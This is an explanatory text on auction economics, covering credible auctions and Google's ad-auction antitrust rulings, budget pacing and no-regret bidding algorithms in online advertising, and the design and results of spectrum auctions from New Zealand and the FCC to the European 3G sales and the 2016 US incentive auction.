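In a second-price auction, the seller is also tempted to invent a bid just below the highest one, as Vickrey feared, and the winner can't tell a fake bid from a real one.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li analysed this temptation in *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020). They call an auction credible if the seller can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect. They proved that an auction that maximizes revenue can have any two of the following properties but not all three: credibility, sealed bids, and a dominant strategy of bidding one's true value.

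- A second-price auction with sealed bids has a dominant strategy but isn't credible.
- A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows exactly what they should pay, but bidders have to work out how much to shade.
- A rising-bid auction with the right reserve is credible and has a dominant strategy, but bidders have to take part while the price rises.

If the reserve in a rising-bid auction is already optimal, the seller doesn't gain by inventing another bidder to push up the price after the last rival has left. Suppose values are uniform on 0 to 1, the reserve is 0.5 and the last rival drops out at 0.7. The remaining bidder's value is then between 0.7 and 1. If the seller pretends that somebody else is still bidding and continues to 0.8, the bidder stays with probability 2/3, so the seller earns 0.53 on average instead of a certain 0.7.

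Bidders in repeated auctions can test whether the seller uses their bids to set prices. In an honest second-price auction, a bidder wins at prices below 8 equally often whether they bid 8 or 10. If a bidder chooses randomly between the two bids and wins at those prices far less often when bidding 10, the seller is probably using the bid to set the price. The test needs many similar auctions, and it detects only prices that depend on the bidder's own bid, so it won't reveal a seller who raises prices for everybody.

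The theorem offers a justification for display advertising's move to first-price rules, although that move left bidders with a harder problem to solve.

### The rulings against Google

Google sells search ads under rules it can change at any time. An advertiser sees what it pays per click but not its rivals' bids or quality scores, so it cannot easily tell a change in the rules from stronger competition.

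In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The judge, Mehta (2025), wrote in *United States v. Google LLC* that these contracts had let Google raise text ad prices without meaningful competition. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency*, the opinion describes internal "pricing knobs" that Google used to raise prices by 5% to 15% at a time. Google's own surveys found that advertisers had noticed the higher costs but didn't realize Google was causing them.

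These findings concern changes to the rules, whereas Akbarpour and Li studied cheating with invented bids, but the advertisers' difficulty is much the same. The findings also bear on the reserve formula, which gives the price a monopolist would charge. A seller who uses it will lose some customers if they can easily go elsewhere. If they can't, the formula works as intended, but courts may object to the result.

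Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, to stop it from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning" them. He refused to make Google give advertisers detailed data on individual searches. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (December 2025) leaves the details to a proposal from the government. Google will have to report certain changes periodically to a technical committee and, for each one, show either that it has told the public or why it need not. These include changes that result from experiments on part of its traffic, but not the experiments themselves. The judgment lasts six years and doesn't limit ad prices.

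Both sides have appealed. In October 2026 Google asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026), and the two sides jointly asked the court to hear the case as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

A separate case concerned display advertising, where Google ran both the leading exchange, AdX, and the software that publishers use to sell their slots. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally tied the two. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes several of the policies at issue. Under "Last Look", Google's exchange could see the best competing price before it bid. "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher reserve for Google than for other buyers, so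 they could no longer use personal reserves against a dominant bidder.

In September 2026 Judge Brinkema rejected the government's request to make Google sell AdX and imposed six years of conduct rules instead. Google's software for publishers must treat other exchanges as it treats AdX and share the same real-time data with them. Montoya, who would have preferred a breakup, considers these rules a good first step but expects the outcome to depend on enforcement. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge also declined to make Google publish the code that runs the auctions in its publisher software. Without that code, bidders and publishers can't check the auction rules themselves and will have to rely on a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee.

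## Automated bidding under a budget

The bidding rules so far assume that a bidder can pay every time it wins. An advertiser with $100 to spend today cannot, and this limit links auctions that would otherwise be separate, because money spent in the morning is not available in the afternoon. Bidding its full value is then no longer the advertiser's best strategy, even under second-price rules.

### Making the money last

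Suppose a website sells 1,000 advertising slots over a day in second-price auctions. Each slot is worth $0.80 to an advertiser with a budget of $100, and the highest rival bid is uniformly distributed between $0 and $1. If the advertiser bids $0.80, it wins 80% of the auctions at an average price of $0.40. It spends $0.32 per auction on average and runs out of money after about 312 auctions. By then it has won about 250 slots worth $200, for a surplus of $100.

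If the bidder bids a lower amount b, it wins a share b of the auctions at an average price of b/2, so it spends b²/2 per auction. The budget allows $0.10 per auction, and setting b²/2 = 0.10 gives b = $0.447. This bid wins about 447 slots worth $358 and leaves a surplus of $258.

| Bid | Auctions until the money runs out | Slots won | Spent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 312 | 250 | $100 | $100 |
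| $0.60 | 556 | 333 | $100 | $167 |
| $0.50 | 800 | 400 | $100 | $220 |
| $0.447 | 1,000 | 447 | $100 | $258 |
| $0.40 | 1,000 | 400 | $80 | $240 |
| $0.30 | 1,000 | 300 | $45 | $195 |

This profit curve has a sharp peak at the best bid, unlike the curve in a first-price auction, which is flat near the best bid. Bidding a cent too low costs about $3.60 over the day, and bidding a cent too high costs about $7.80. The advertiser could also make the budget last by throttling, which here means bidding $0.80 in 312 randomly chosen auctions. But it would still pay $0.40 per slot instead of $0.22, and its surplus would still be $100.

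When slots differ in value, the advertiser should multiply every value by the same factor. Let μ be the extra surplus that one more dollar of budget would bring. Buying a slot worth v at price p gains v − p but uses up p dollars that could have earned μ each elsewhere. The slot is worth buying only if v − p is at least μ × p, which means that

p ≤ v/(1 + μ).

In a second-price auction the advertiser wins exactly these slots by bidding v/(1 + μ). In the example μ is about 0.79, so the advertiser bids 0.56 times each slot's value. It bids about $0.45 for a slot worth $0.80 and loses it if the price is $0.50, but it wins a slot worth $0.40 at a price of $0.20. The second slot is the better buy because ten dollars spent on slots like it brings a surplus of $10, compared with $6 for slots like the first. If the budget is large enough to buy every slot priced below its value, μ is zero and the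 advertiser bids its full values. Scaling every bid by the same factor is called pacing. Platforms also use it in first-price auctions, where it is not generally optimal.

### Finding the factor while bidding

An advertiser rarely knows the distribution of rival bids in advance, so it has to find the factor as it goes. Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, analysed a simple way to do this:

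1. Divide the budget by the number of auctions to get a target spend per auction, here $0.10. Start with μ = 0.
2. In each auction, bid v/(1 + μ), or whatever money is left if that is less.
3. If the auction cost more than the target, raise μ in proportion to the difference. If it cost less, lower μ in the same way, but never below zero.

With a step size of 0.1, for example, μ falls by 0.01 after a lost auction and rises by 0.02 after a win at $0.30. The changes balance on average when the advertiser spends $0.10 per auction, which happens at a bid of $0.447.

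If rival bids keep coming from the same distribution, pacing does as well in the long run as if the advertiser had known the distribution from the start. No method can guarantee that if rival bids can change in any way. Suppose slots worth $0.80 cost $0.40 all morning, and the 500 afternoon slots will cost either $0.10 each or more than $0.80. An advertiser that spends its whole $100 budget in the morning gains $100. Saving $50 for the afternoon would raise its gain to $400 if the afternoon slots are cheap and cut it to $50 if they are expensive. Balseiro and Gur showed that pacing still guarantees as large a share of the ideal result as any method can, as Stanford GSB's *Where the Bidding Never Stops* explains.

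Most advertisers leave this work to the platform. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that all major advertising platforms offer automated budget management. The advertiser enters a budget and the most it would pay, and the platform's software bids on its behalf.

### Regret

Computer scientists judge a bidding algorithm by its regret, which is how much more the bidder would have earned per auction by making the best single bid every time, chosen with hindsight. The section on past prices described a bidder with a value of 80 and a record of ten first-price auctions. The best single bid, just above 53, would have earned that bidder an average of 18.9. Bidding 40 every time would have won three auctions and earned an average of 12, a regret of 6.9.

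A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as the number of auctions grows, whatever the rivals do. One of the best known, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and picks each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. The choice must be random because rivals who can predict a bid can make it fail every time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives an upper bound on the regret. With 100 possible bids and profits between $0 and $1, the bound is 4.3 cents per auction after 10,000 auctions and 0.43 cents after a million.

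Having no regret is a lower standard than Nash equilibrium. When every bidder has no regret, the record of all their bids forms a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that nobody would have done better by choosing one bid at the start and keeping it. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but bids that never settle can meet it too. In Hartline's example, two people play a version of rock-paper-scissors and always respond to each other's last move. They cycle through the same six combinations forever, and neither has any regret.

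### When everyone paces

If one advertiser lowers its bids, its rivals pay less and can afford to bid more, which affects the first advertiser in turn. In a pacing equilibrium, each advertiser scales its bids by a factor such that it either spends its whole budget or bids its full values. Suppose two advertisers value each of 1,000 slots at $1 and have $250 each. If both bid $0.50 and split the ties, each wins 500 slots and spends its whole budget.

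Balseiro and Gur proved, under strong assumptions, that if every bidder uses their algorithm, the bids converge and, in a large market, no bidder gains much by switching to another strategy. But in general, finding an equilibrium of the pacing game in second-price auctions is PPAD-hard, so simple algorithms can't be relied on to reach one quickly.

Gaitonde and colleagues therefore asked how well a market works if the bids never settle. They measured this by liquid welfare, which is the value of the slots each advertiser wins, capped at its budget and summed over advertisers. They proved that if every advertiser paces its bids, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per auction over time. The result holds for first-price, second-price and GSP auctions, including when advertisers' values are correlated. Even at a pacing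 equilibrium, a second-price auction can't guarantee more than half, so its worst-case guarantee is no weaker when bids never settle.

Liquid welfare is a crude measure, though. In the example with a $100 budget, truthful bidding wins slots worth $200 and pacing wins slots worth $358, but both count as $100. The guarantee also depends on the algorithm. Without budgets, low regret guarantees some efficiency in many auction formats, but Gaitonde and colleagues show that with budgets it guarantees none. In their simulations with Bing data, a rival algorithm called Adam was the better choice for an individual advertiser because it had lower regret than pacing, but it produced lower liquid welfare.

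### Do real bidders learn like this?

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, tested the idea on one week of bids from nine Bing advertising accounts in the same industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. For each listing (an ad and its keyword), they estimated the value per click as the one that would make the observed bids look best. At this value, almost 30% of listings had practically no regret. The rest were spread fairly evenly between no regret and 40% regret, which means earning 60% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values.

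The researchers suggest that the advertisers whose listings had high regret were still learning. But advertisers who were simply bidding badly would look the same, and an advertiser whose value changed during the week could also appear to have regret.

Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, set a harder test by predicting bids not used to fit the model. In their main learning model, bidders adjust their bids each hour in the direction that would have raised profit in the previous hour. Using two weeks of hourly Bing data on several thousand bidders, they estimated each bidder's value and adjustment size from the first 90%, then predicted the last 10%. They compared these predictions with those from a model in which bidders best-respond to the previous hour, and from methods that only extrapolate from past bids. In a second test, they predicted daytime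 bids from night-time bids, using only days when the daytime bids were clearly higher.

| Average prediction error | Similar periods | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (uses the last two bids) | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Prophet (Facebook's forecasting software) | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Learning model | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response | 27.4% | 19.7% |

Past bids gave the most accurate predictions when conditions were stable, with the learning model close behind, but the learning model was the most accurate when conditions changed. The best-response model predicted poorly in the stable test because real bidders change their bids much more gradually than the theory implies.

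Part of the learning model's advantage came from the hourly data on clicks and prices it received during the test, which the methods based on past bids did not have. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the same data to a neural network, it did almost as well. They also studied only the ordinary change between night and day, which is weaker evidence about how advertisers would respond to new auction rules, the response a search engine would most like to predict.

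### How a seller can exploit a learning buyer

An algorithm can have no regret and still be predictable enough for a seller to exploit. Suppose a seller holds 300 first-price auctions with only one buyer. In each auction the buyer's value is $4 with probability 1/4, $2 with probability 1/4 and $1 with probability 1/2. A fixed reserve of $4, $2 or $1 earns the seller an average of $1 per auction, or $300 in total.

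Now suppose that the buyer uses an algorithm that, for each value, chooses the bid with the best total profit so far. The seller sets a reserve of $2 for the first 100 auctions and $1 for the other 200. After the reserve falls, a buyer with a value of $4 should switch to bidding $1, for a profit of $3 instead of $2. But in the algorithm's records the $2 bid has a head start of 100 auctions, and the $1 bid catches up only at the end. (Reserves a cent lower would break the ties in the seller's favour.)

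| Value | Expected number of auctions | Bid in the first 100 | Bid in the last 200 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 75 | $2 | $2 | $150 |
| $2 | 75 | $2 | $1 | $100 |
| $1 | 150 | none | $1 | $100 |

The seller earns $350, about 17% more than with any fixed reserve. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that every "mean-based" algorithm has the same weakness. These algorithms, which include multiplicative weights, rarely pick a bid whose past average payoff is clearly worse than the best. A seller free to set any rules can take nearly the buyer's whole value, $600 in the example, by giving the item away at first so that the buyer learns to bid high, then charging high prices near the end. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to many buyers. In ordinary formats, where bidding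 above one's value never helps, the seller's best strategy is a first-price auction with falling reserves, which earns less than the buyer's whole value.

These are proofs about what a seller could do. The only field evidence Braverman and colleagues mention is anecdotal evidence that search engines change reserve prices over time in auctions with a single bidder. They also describe the behavior of Bing bidders as largely consistent with no-regret learning, which is generous because 70% of listings in the data had noticeable regret.

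Buyers can protect themselves by using an algorithm that meets a stricter regret standard. In the example, the buyer adapted at once when its value was $2 but not when its value was $4. If it had always bid with a value of $4 as it did with a value of $2, its average profit on those auctions would have been $2.67 instead of $2. An algorithm that also avoided this kind of regret would have stopped the seller from gaining.

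*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows how to give any no-regret algorithm this protection. The algorithm learns what share of the buyer's values should get each bid, instead of learning a separate bid for each value. In the example, it might start by bidding $2 on the top half of values and nothing on the rest, then gradually move the dividing lines. If every buyer does this, the seller's average revenue can't stay above that of the best fixed auction, even if the seller changes the format every round. The main conditions are that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and that a bid of zero costs nothing. The method requires each buyer to know the distribution of its own values, and the proof doesn't cover budgets.

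### How a rival can exploit a learning buyer

A competitor who knows that an advertiser is pacing can also try to exploit this. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) studies two bidders with budgets, where one uses a simple pacing algorithm and the other knows the algorithm and plans against it.

They first show that a rival with a budget may gain by splitting its play into phases, even against an opponent who adapts instantly. In their example, two players each choose between two actions and earn something only if they match. Matching on the first action gives the rival 3 and costs it 3. Matching on the second gives it 1 for free. The rival can spend 0.5 per round on average, so with a steady mix it can't play the first action often enough for the other player to match it, and it earns at most 1 per round. If it instead plays the first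 action for the first sixth of the rounds and the second for the rest, it earns an average of 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 1.33 per round.

Fikioris and colleagues then prove that the rival can't do meaningfully better than this kind of phased plan against the pacing algorithm. Any extra gain per auction shrinks to zero as the number of auctions grows. This is reassuring because platforms use similar algorithms. The paper also gives an example in which a rival can do meaningfully better than a phased plan against a different gradient-based algorithm. But even against the pacing algorithm, a rival who plans ahead can do better than one who also paces. The proof covers only two bidders, and it fails if the pacing bidder's values can be arbitrarily small compared with the rival's.

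A market's designer can make manipulation harder too. In *Bring Your Own Objective*, Narang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose selling a data centre's network capacity in second-price auctions, repeated as often as a signal could travel to its destination and back. Programs bid from budgets of real money or tokens. To discourage them from bidding high early to drive off rivals, the system shows them only a rough summary of recent prices and charges them at the end. The researchers have so far tested the system only in simulations.

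### Bidding to a target return

Many advertisers give the platform a target instead of a value. They ask it to win as many conversions (such as sales or sign-ups) as possible at an average cost of, say, at most $20 each. The price of a slot then matters only because of the limit on the average, so second-price rules lose their main advantage.

Suppose each slot has a 2% chance of producing a conversion, so that at the target of $20 per conversion a slot is worth $0.40. There are again 1,000 second-price auctions, with the highest rival bid uniform on $0 to $1. A bid of $0.40 wins 400 slots at an average price of $0.20, or $10 per conversion, which is half the target. The software can therefore raise its bid to $0.80. It then wins 800 slots at an average price of $0.40, which meets the target exactly because the slots that cost less than $0.40 offset those that cost more.

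| Target entered | Bid | Conversions | Paid | Profit if a conversion is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.80 | 16 | $320 | $0 |
| $10 | $0.40 | 8 | $80 | $80 |

An advertiser who gains $20 from a conversion and enters $20 as its target makes no profit. If it enters $10, the software bids what a slot is worth to the advertiser, which then earns $80, the most it can earn in this example. Advertisers who care about profit therefore have a reason to understate their targets. To do that well, they need to know about their rivals' bids, which second-price rules were supposed to make unnecessary. The instruction makes more sense for a company that wants to grow as fast as possible without losing money.

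Under a target cost, as under a budget, the best bid is a fixed multiple of each slot's value at the target price, but the multiple is at least 1. Bidding below that value can only miss slots that would have added conversions and left room under the target to buy more. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) includes this minimum in its model. When an advertiser sets several limits, such as a budget and a target cost, the software needs one multiplier for each. According to *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026), the software's task is then to keep adjusting these multipliers.

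Gaitonde and colleagues report that Brendan Lucier and others later extended the guarantee of half the best possible liquid welfare to bidders with limits on their average return. The guarantee takes the advertisers' limits as given. If advertisers understate their targets to protect their profits, a market can meet the guarantee and still give many slots to the wrong advertisers.

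## Spectrum auctions: selling related licences, and the results around the world

The value of a radio licence to a phone company depends on which other licences the company holds. Licences for neighbouring regions may be complements, meaning they are worth more together than apart, because customers can travel between the regions without losing service. Licences for two similar frequencies in the same city are closer to substitutes, so a company that has one will pay less for the other. A bidder therefore can't value one licence until it knows which others it will win.

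### Why separate sales go wrong

When a seller offers related licences one after another, bidders have to guess the later prices. In 1981 RCA auctioned seven identical leases on a communications satellite one at a time. The first went for $14.4 million and the sixth for $10.7 million, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cancelled the sale because the prices discriminated between customers.

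New Zealand sold its licences in 1990 through simultaneous sealed-bid, second-price auctions, one for each licence. A bidder who wanted one of several similar licences had to guess which would attract the fewest rivals, or bid on several and risk winning too many. Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy when a single item is sold and values are private, but here a licence's value to a bidder depended on the results of the other auctions. There was no reserve price, and one company that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6, while another that bid NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000.

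### The auction of 1994

When Congress told the FCC to start auctioning licences, economists proposed a new format, the simultaneous multiple-round auction. Milgrom and Wilson developed much of it, though historians and philosophers dispute who deserves the credit. The FCC first used it in July 1994, selling ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million.

All the licences are on sale at the same time, in a series of rounds. In each round a bidder can bid on any licences it likes, and everybody then sees the results. Bidders don't have to guess prices, because they can watch them and change their plans.

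The highest bid on each licence becomes the standing bid, and whoever made it must buy the licence at that price unless somebody bids more. This keeps bidders from naming prices they don't intend to pay. A new bid must beat the standing bid by a minimum step, typically 5% to 10%, which keeps bidders from stretching out the auction with tiny increases.

The activity rule stops bidders from waiting. Without it, every bidder would prefer to watch the others and bid at the end, and nobody would learn anything from the early prices. Each licence counts for a number of bidding units, and a bidder's deposit determines how many units it can bid on. To keep that eligibility, the bidder must be active on a set share of those units in each round, by holding the standing bid or placing a new one. If the share is 95% and a bidder with 100 units is active on only 57, its eligibility falls to 60 for the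 rest of the auction. The early sales began with a low share and raised it in stages.

The closing rule keeps every licence open until a round passes with no new bid on any of them. If licences closed one by one, a bidder who lost its preferred licence late might find the alternatives already sold.

Suppose three companies each want one of two similar licences, and value it at 10, 8 and 6. Whichever company is not currently winning a licence bids on the cheaper one, so the two prices rise together. When both reach about 6, the third company drops out, and the two companies that value the licences most win them at nearly the same price. None of the companies had to guess which licence to bid on.

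The format works less well for complements. Suppose a national company values licences A and B at 20 together but only 4 each alone. One local firm values A at 9 and another values B at 13. The national company outbids the first firm and holds A at 9. When the price of B reaches 11, the pair costs 20, which is all it is worth to the company. But stopping would leave the company with A alone, at a loss of 5, so it continues, wins B at 13 and loses 2. The local firms value the licences at 22 in total, so the licences also go to the company that values them less.

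Economists call this the exposure problem. A company that foresees it may not bid at all, even when it values the pair more than its rivals do. As a partial remedy, the early rules let a bidder withdraw a standing bid if it paid the shortfall when the licence later sold for less.

### Why bidders ask for less than they want

Suppose two identical licences are for sale in an auction with a rising price, and two companies each want both, valuing them at 10 apiece. If both companies keep bidding for two, the price of each licence rises to 10, the seller earns 20 and neither company makes a profit. If each bids for only one, demand equals supply at once, the price stays at zero and each company gains 10.

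The companies don't need an agreement to do this. If one asks for a single licence, the other can win both only by pushing the price to 10, where it gains nothing. Asking for one licence is therefore a best response to the other company doing the same, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of a single auction and doesn't depend on a threat of later retaliation.

Economists call this demand reduction, and it can also leave licences with companies that value them less. Suppose company A wants two licences worth 10 each and company B wants one, worth v. If A competes for both, it pays v for each and gains 2 × (10 − v). If A settles for one at a price of zero, it gains 10, which is more whenever v is above 5. If v is 6, A settles, B gets a licence that A values at 10, and the seller gets nothing instead of 12.

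The second-price logic fails here because a bidder's offer for a second unit can set the price of its first. The same problem arises in sales of government debt. McMillan writes in *Market Design* (2003) that governments adopted uniform-price auctions for bonds partly by analogy with second-price auctions for one item. He points out that with many units, bidders shade their offers to lower the price of everything they buy, so we can't tell from theory which format raises more.

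### Third-generation licences in 2000

In 2000, six European countries auctioned very similar licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, at quite different prices. The table lists the sales by date, and the revenue figures come from Klemperer's *Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (2002).

| Country | On sale | Bidders | Euros per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5 licences | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands | 5 licences | 6 | 170 |
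| Germany | 12 blocks | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | 5 licences | 6 | 240 |
| Austria | 12 blocks | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | 4 licences | 4 | 20 |

Telecom shares fell during the year, which explains part of the decline. But the Dutch sale, held between the British and German ones, raised about a quarter as much per head as either. Klemperer estimates that the licences were worth between 300 and 700 euros per head in all six countries.

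He argues that the number of serious bidders and whether they competed with each other determined the results. Standard auction theory takes the number of bidders as given and assumes that they don't collude.

A rising auction can discourage weak companies from entering. Suppose an incumbent values a licence at 10, a newcomer values it at 6, and preparing a bid costs 1. In a rising auction the incumbent can always outbid the newcomer, so the newcomer expects to lose and stays away. The incumbent then pays the reserve price. In a first-price sealed-bid auction the incumbent bids less than 10 and can't raise its bid later, so the newcomer has some chance of winning and may decide that entering is worth the cost.

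The Netherlands had five incumbent phone companies and five licences, and no company could win more than one. Klemperer and others predicted the poor result in the Dutch press. Only one newcomer took part, and it had complained that the rising-price format gave it very little chance.

The UK had only four incumbents. Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the government, and the advisers expected it to sell four licences. They therefore planned an "Anglo-Dutch" auction, in which prices rise until there is one more bidder than there are licences, and the remaining bidders then make sealed bids. When a fifth licence became available, at least one newcomer was certain to win, so they switched to an ordinary rising auction. The government also held its sale before any other country did, partly to make sure companies would enter.

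In Switzerland, mergers and withdrawals just before the auction left four bidders for four licences, and they paid the reserve price. A week earlier, analysts had expected the auction to raise 400 to 600 euros per head of population. The government tried to cancel the sale, but its own rules didn't allow it.

Austria's result looks like demand reduction. Six companies bid for twelve blocks and stopped just above the reserve price with two blocks each. Telekom Austria had announced beforehand that it would be satisfied with two if the others behaved similarly. Germany also sold twelve blocks in an ascending auction, and six companies also won two each, but at more than six times the price. After the seventh bidder left, the two largest companies kept trying for a third block and raised the price by billions of euros before giving up without one. The same rules allowed both outcomes, so the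 format alone can't explain the difference.

Denmark's sale in late 2001 is the best evidence that the format matters as well. Denmark had four incumbents and four licences, much like the Netherlands, and telecom shares had fallen to a third of their level at the time of the Dutch auction. The government chose sealed bids, and all four winners paid the fourth-highest bid. A serious newcomer entered, and revenue per head was more than twice that of any of the other three European 3G auctions held since late 2000.

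Hong Kong's advisers wanted the same rule but feared public anger if the three highest bids became known. They proposed an equivalent auction in which the price would rise and bidders would drop out in secret until the number remaining fell from four to three. The four winners, including the one that had just tried to leave, would pay the price at that point. The stronger incumbents lobbied to stop the auction when the number fell from five to four instead, which sounded like a small change.

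After the change, a losing bidder's limit set the price, so a strong company could set its own limit very high without any risk of having to pay it. Newcomers then had little hope of winning. Four companies entered and paid the reserve price, and revenue was perhaps a third to a half of what the government had expected. One company that reportedly lobbied for the change was happy with the fourth-price rule in Denmark, where it was a potential newcomer.

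### How much the famous ranking matters

The Dutch planners seem to have chosen a rising auction partly because Milgrom and Weber had shown that it earns at least as much as a sealed-bid auction when bidders' estimates are related. According to Klemperer, the FCC made its choice in 1994 largely for the same reason.

A bidder profits from knowing something the seller doesn't. In a rising auction, the winner pays the price at which the runner-up drops out. If the bidders' values are related, that price also reveals something about the winner's value, so it follows the winner's value more closely and the winner makes less profit.

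Suppose two bidders each have a value that is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, both uniform on 0 to 1, and each bidder knows only their own total. The rising auction then earns the seller 15/18 on average, about 7% more than the 14/18 from the first-price auction.

John Riley and Huagang Li calculated the effect for values that follow a bell curve. Bidders' profits were higher under sealed bids, by about 10% when the correlation between values was 0.3 and about 20% when it was 0.5. If a licence is worth 700 euros a head and sells for 650 in a rising auction, the winner's profit is 50. A 20% higher profit would be 60, so the sealed-bid price would be 640. The theory can account for about 10 euros of a gap that ran from 20 to 650 euros.

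Motty Perry and Philip Reny also showed in 1999 that the ranking can fail when several units are for sale, as they were in most of these auctions. Klemperer knew of no empirical evidence that the effect was important. He criticised governments for designing auctions around a small effect and overlooking larger ones, but his criticism does not challenge Milgrom and Weber's proof.

### What designers reply

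McMillan, who advised the FCC in 1994, calls spectrum auctions "the outstanding success of theory in policy". He cites both how well they matched licences to companies and the billions they raised. The FCC argues that revenue isn't its only goal, since its legal mandate includes promoting competition and the rapid use of new technology. On this view, an auction can succeed even if it raises little money. Klemperer replies that he found no clear evidence that some countries allocated their licences better than others, which leaves revenue as the measurable difference.

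Another defence is that governments ignored part of the advice. The Swiss advisers had recommended a high reserve price along with the rising auction, but politicians, who dislike any risk of not selling, set a very low one. Klemperer agrees that this happened but doesn't think it excuses the advisers. He argues that an adviser should ask what will happen if the client follows only half of the advice, just as doctors have to allow for patients who don't take all their pills.

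The disagreement about formats is narrower than it looks. Klemperer himself chose a rising auction for Britain's five licences because it was unclear who the fifth-strongest bidder would be. The licences also differed in size, and it is hard to work out a sealed bid when each licence's worth depends on the prices of the others. Sealed bids make most sense when there are as many obvious winners as licences.

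Few of the people judging these auctions were outsiders. Kaplan and Zamir (2014), in *Advances in Auctions*, name nine economists who advised regulators or bidders, including Milgrom, Wilson, McMillan and Klemperer. Klemperer's comparison ranks the sale he helped design first. His case is still strong, because the differences between sales are so large and because he and others predicted the Dutch result. But it rests on a handful of sales in different countries, so it can't show precisely how much each cause contributed.

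### Letting companies bid for packages

A company avoids the exposure problem if it can make one bid for a set of licences and win all of them or none. From 2008, several countries, including Britain, Switzerland, Austria and Canada, used the combinatorial clock auction, which allows such bids.

The auctioneer announces prices, and each bidder names the package it wants at those prices. Prices rise for licences with too much demand until demand no longer exceeds supply. Each bidder then makes a final set of sealed bids on as many packages as it likes, within limits that depend on what it asked for earlier. A computer finds the combination of bids with the highest total. A last stage settles the exact frequencies.

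The prices start from the VCG payments, which can be very low when bidders want packages. Suppose a national company bids 10 for A and B together, one local firm bids 8 for A and another bids 8 for B. The local firms win. Without the first local firm, the licences would be worth 10 to the other bidders. With it, the others get 8, so it pays the difference of 2. The second local firm also pays 2, so the government collects 4, although the national company offered 10 for the same licences.

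Designers therefore raise the payments until no losing group has offered more than the winners pay, staying as close as possible to the VCG prices. In the example, each local firm pays 5. But truthful bidding is then no longer a dominant strategy. If the first firm had bid 6 instead of 8, it would still have won, and it would have paid 4 and the other firm 6.

Bidders can also raise their rivals' prices without paying more themselves. Suppose two companies each value one block at 10 and a second block at 4, and two blocks are for sale. If both bid honestly, each wins one block and pays 4. If one company instead bids 9 for a second block, each still wins one block and that company still pays 4, but its rival pays 9.

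Prices that depend on rivals' losing bids can also look unfair. In Switzerland's 2012 auction, Sunrise paid about 482 million francs and Swisscom about 360 million, although Swisscom won far more spectrum. After Austria's 2013 auction, which raised about 2 billion euros, the regulator said many of the final bids had been for the largest packages the rules allowed. Those bids may have been honest, but a company trying to make its rivals pay more would also bid this way.

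Package bidding also becomes unwieldy as the number of licences grows. With 20 licences there are more than a million possible packages, and bidders can't value them all.

### The incentive auction of 2016 and 2017

Television stations held frequencies that phone companies wanted, so in 2016 the FCC ran two linked auctions, one to pay stations to give up their channels and one to sell the cleared spectrum.

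In the buying auction, the FCC offered each station an opening price and then lowered it round by round. A station could leave if the price fell too low, and it then stayed on the air, possibly on a different channel. As more stations left, the remaining channels filled up. Before lowering a station's price, the software checked whether there was still room for it alongside the stations that had left. If there wasn't, its price stopped falling and the FCC had to buy it. An owner with one station did best by staying in until the price fell below what the station was worth.

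The check was hard because nearby stations can't share a channel and sometimes can't use adjacent ones either. Fitting more than 2,000 stations into a smaller band is like colouring a map with few colours and many restrictions, and no known method is fast in every case. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown and his colleagues built a solver that ran eight algorithms in parallel and settled more than 95% of the problems in their simulations within the short time available. If it ran out of time, the auction treated the station as if it didn't fit. The FCC might then pay too much for that station, but it never ended up with one it couldn't place.

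The auction started with an ambitious target and reduced it until the phone companies' bids covered the cost.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear (MHz) | Cost of buying out stations | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

In the end, 175 stations shared about $10 billion, and the government kept more than $7 billion after costs.

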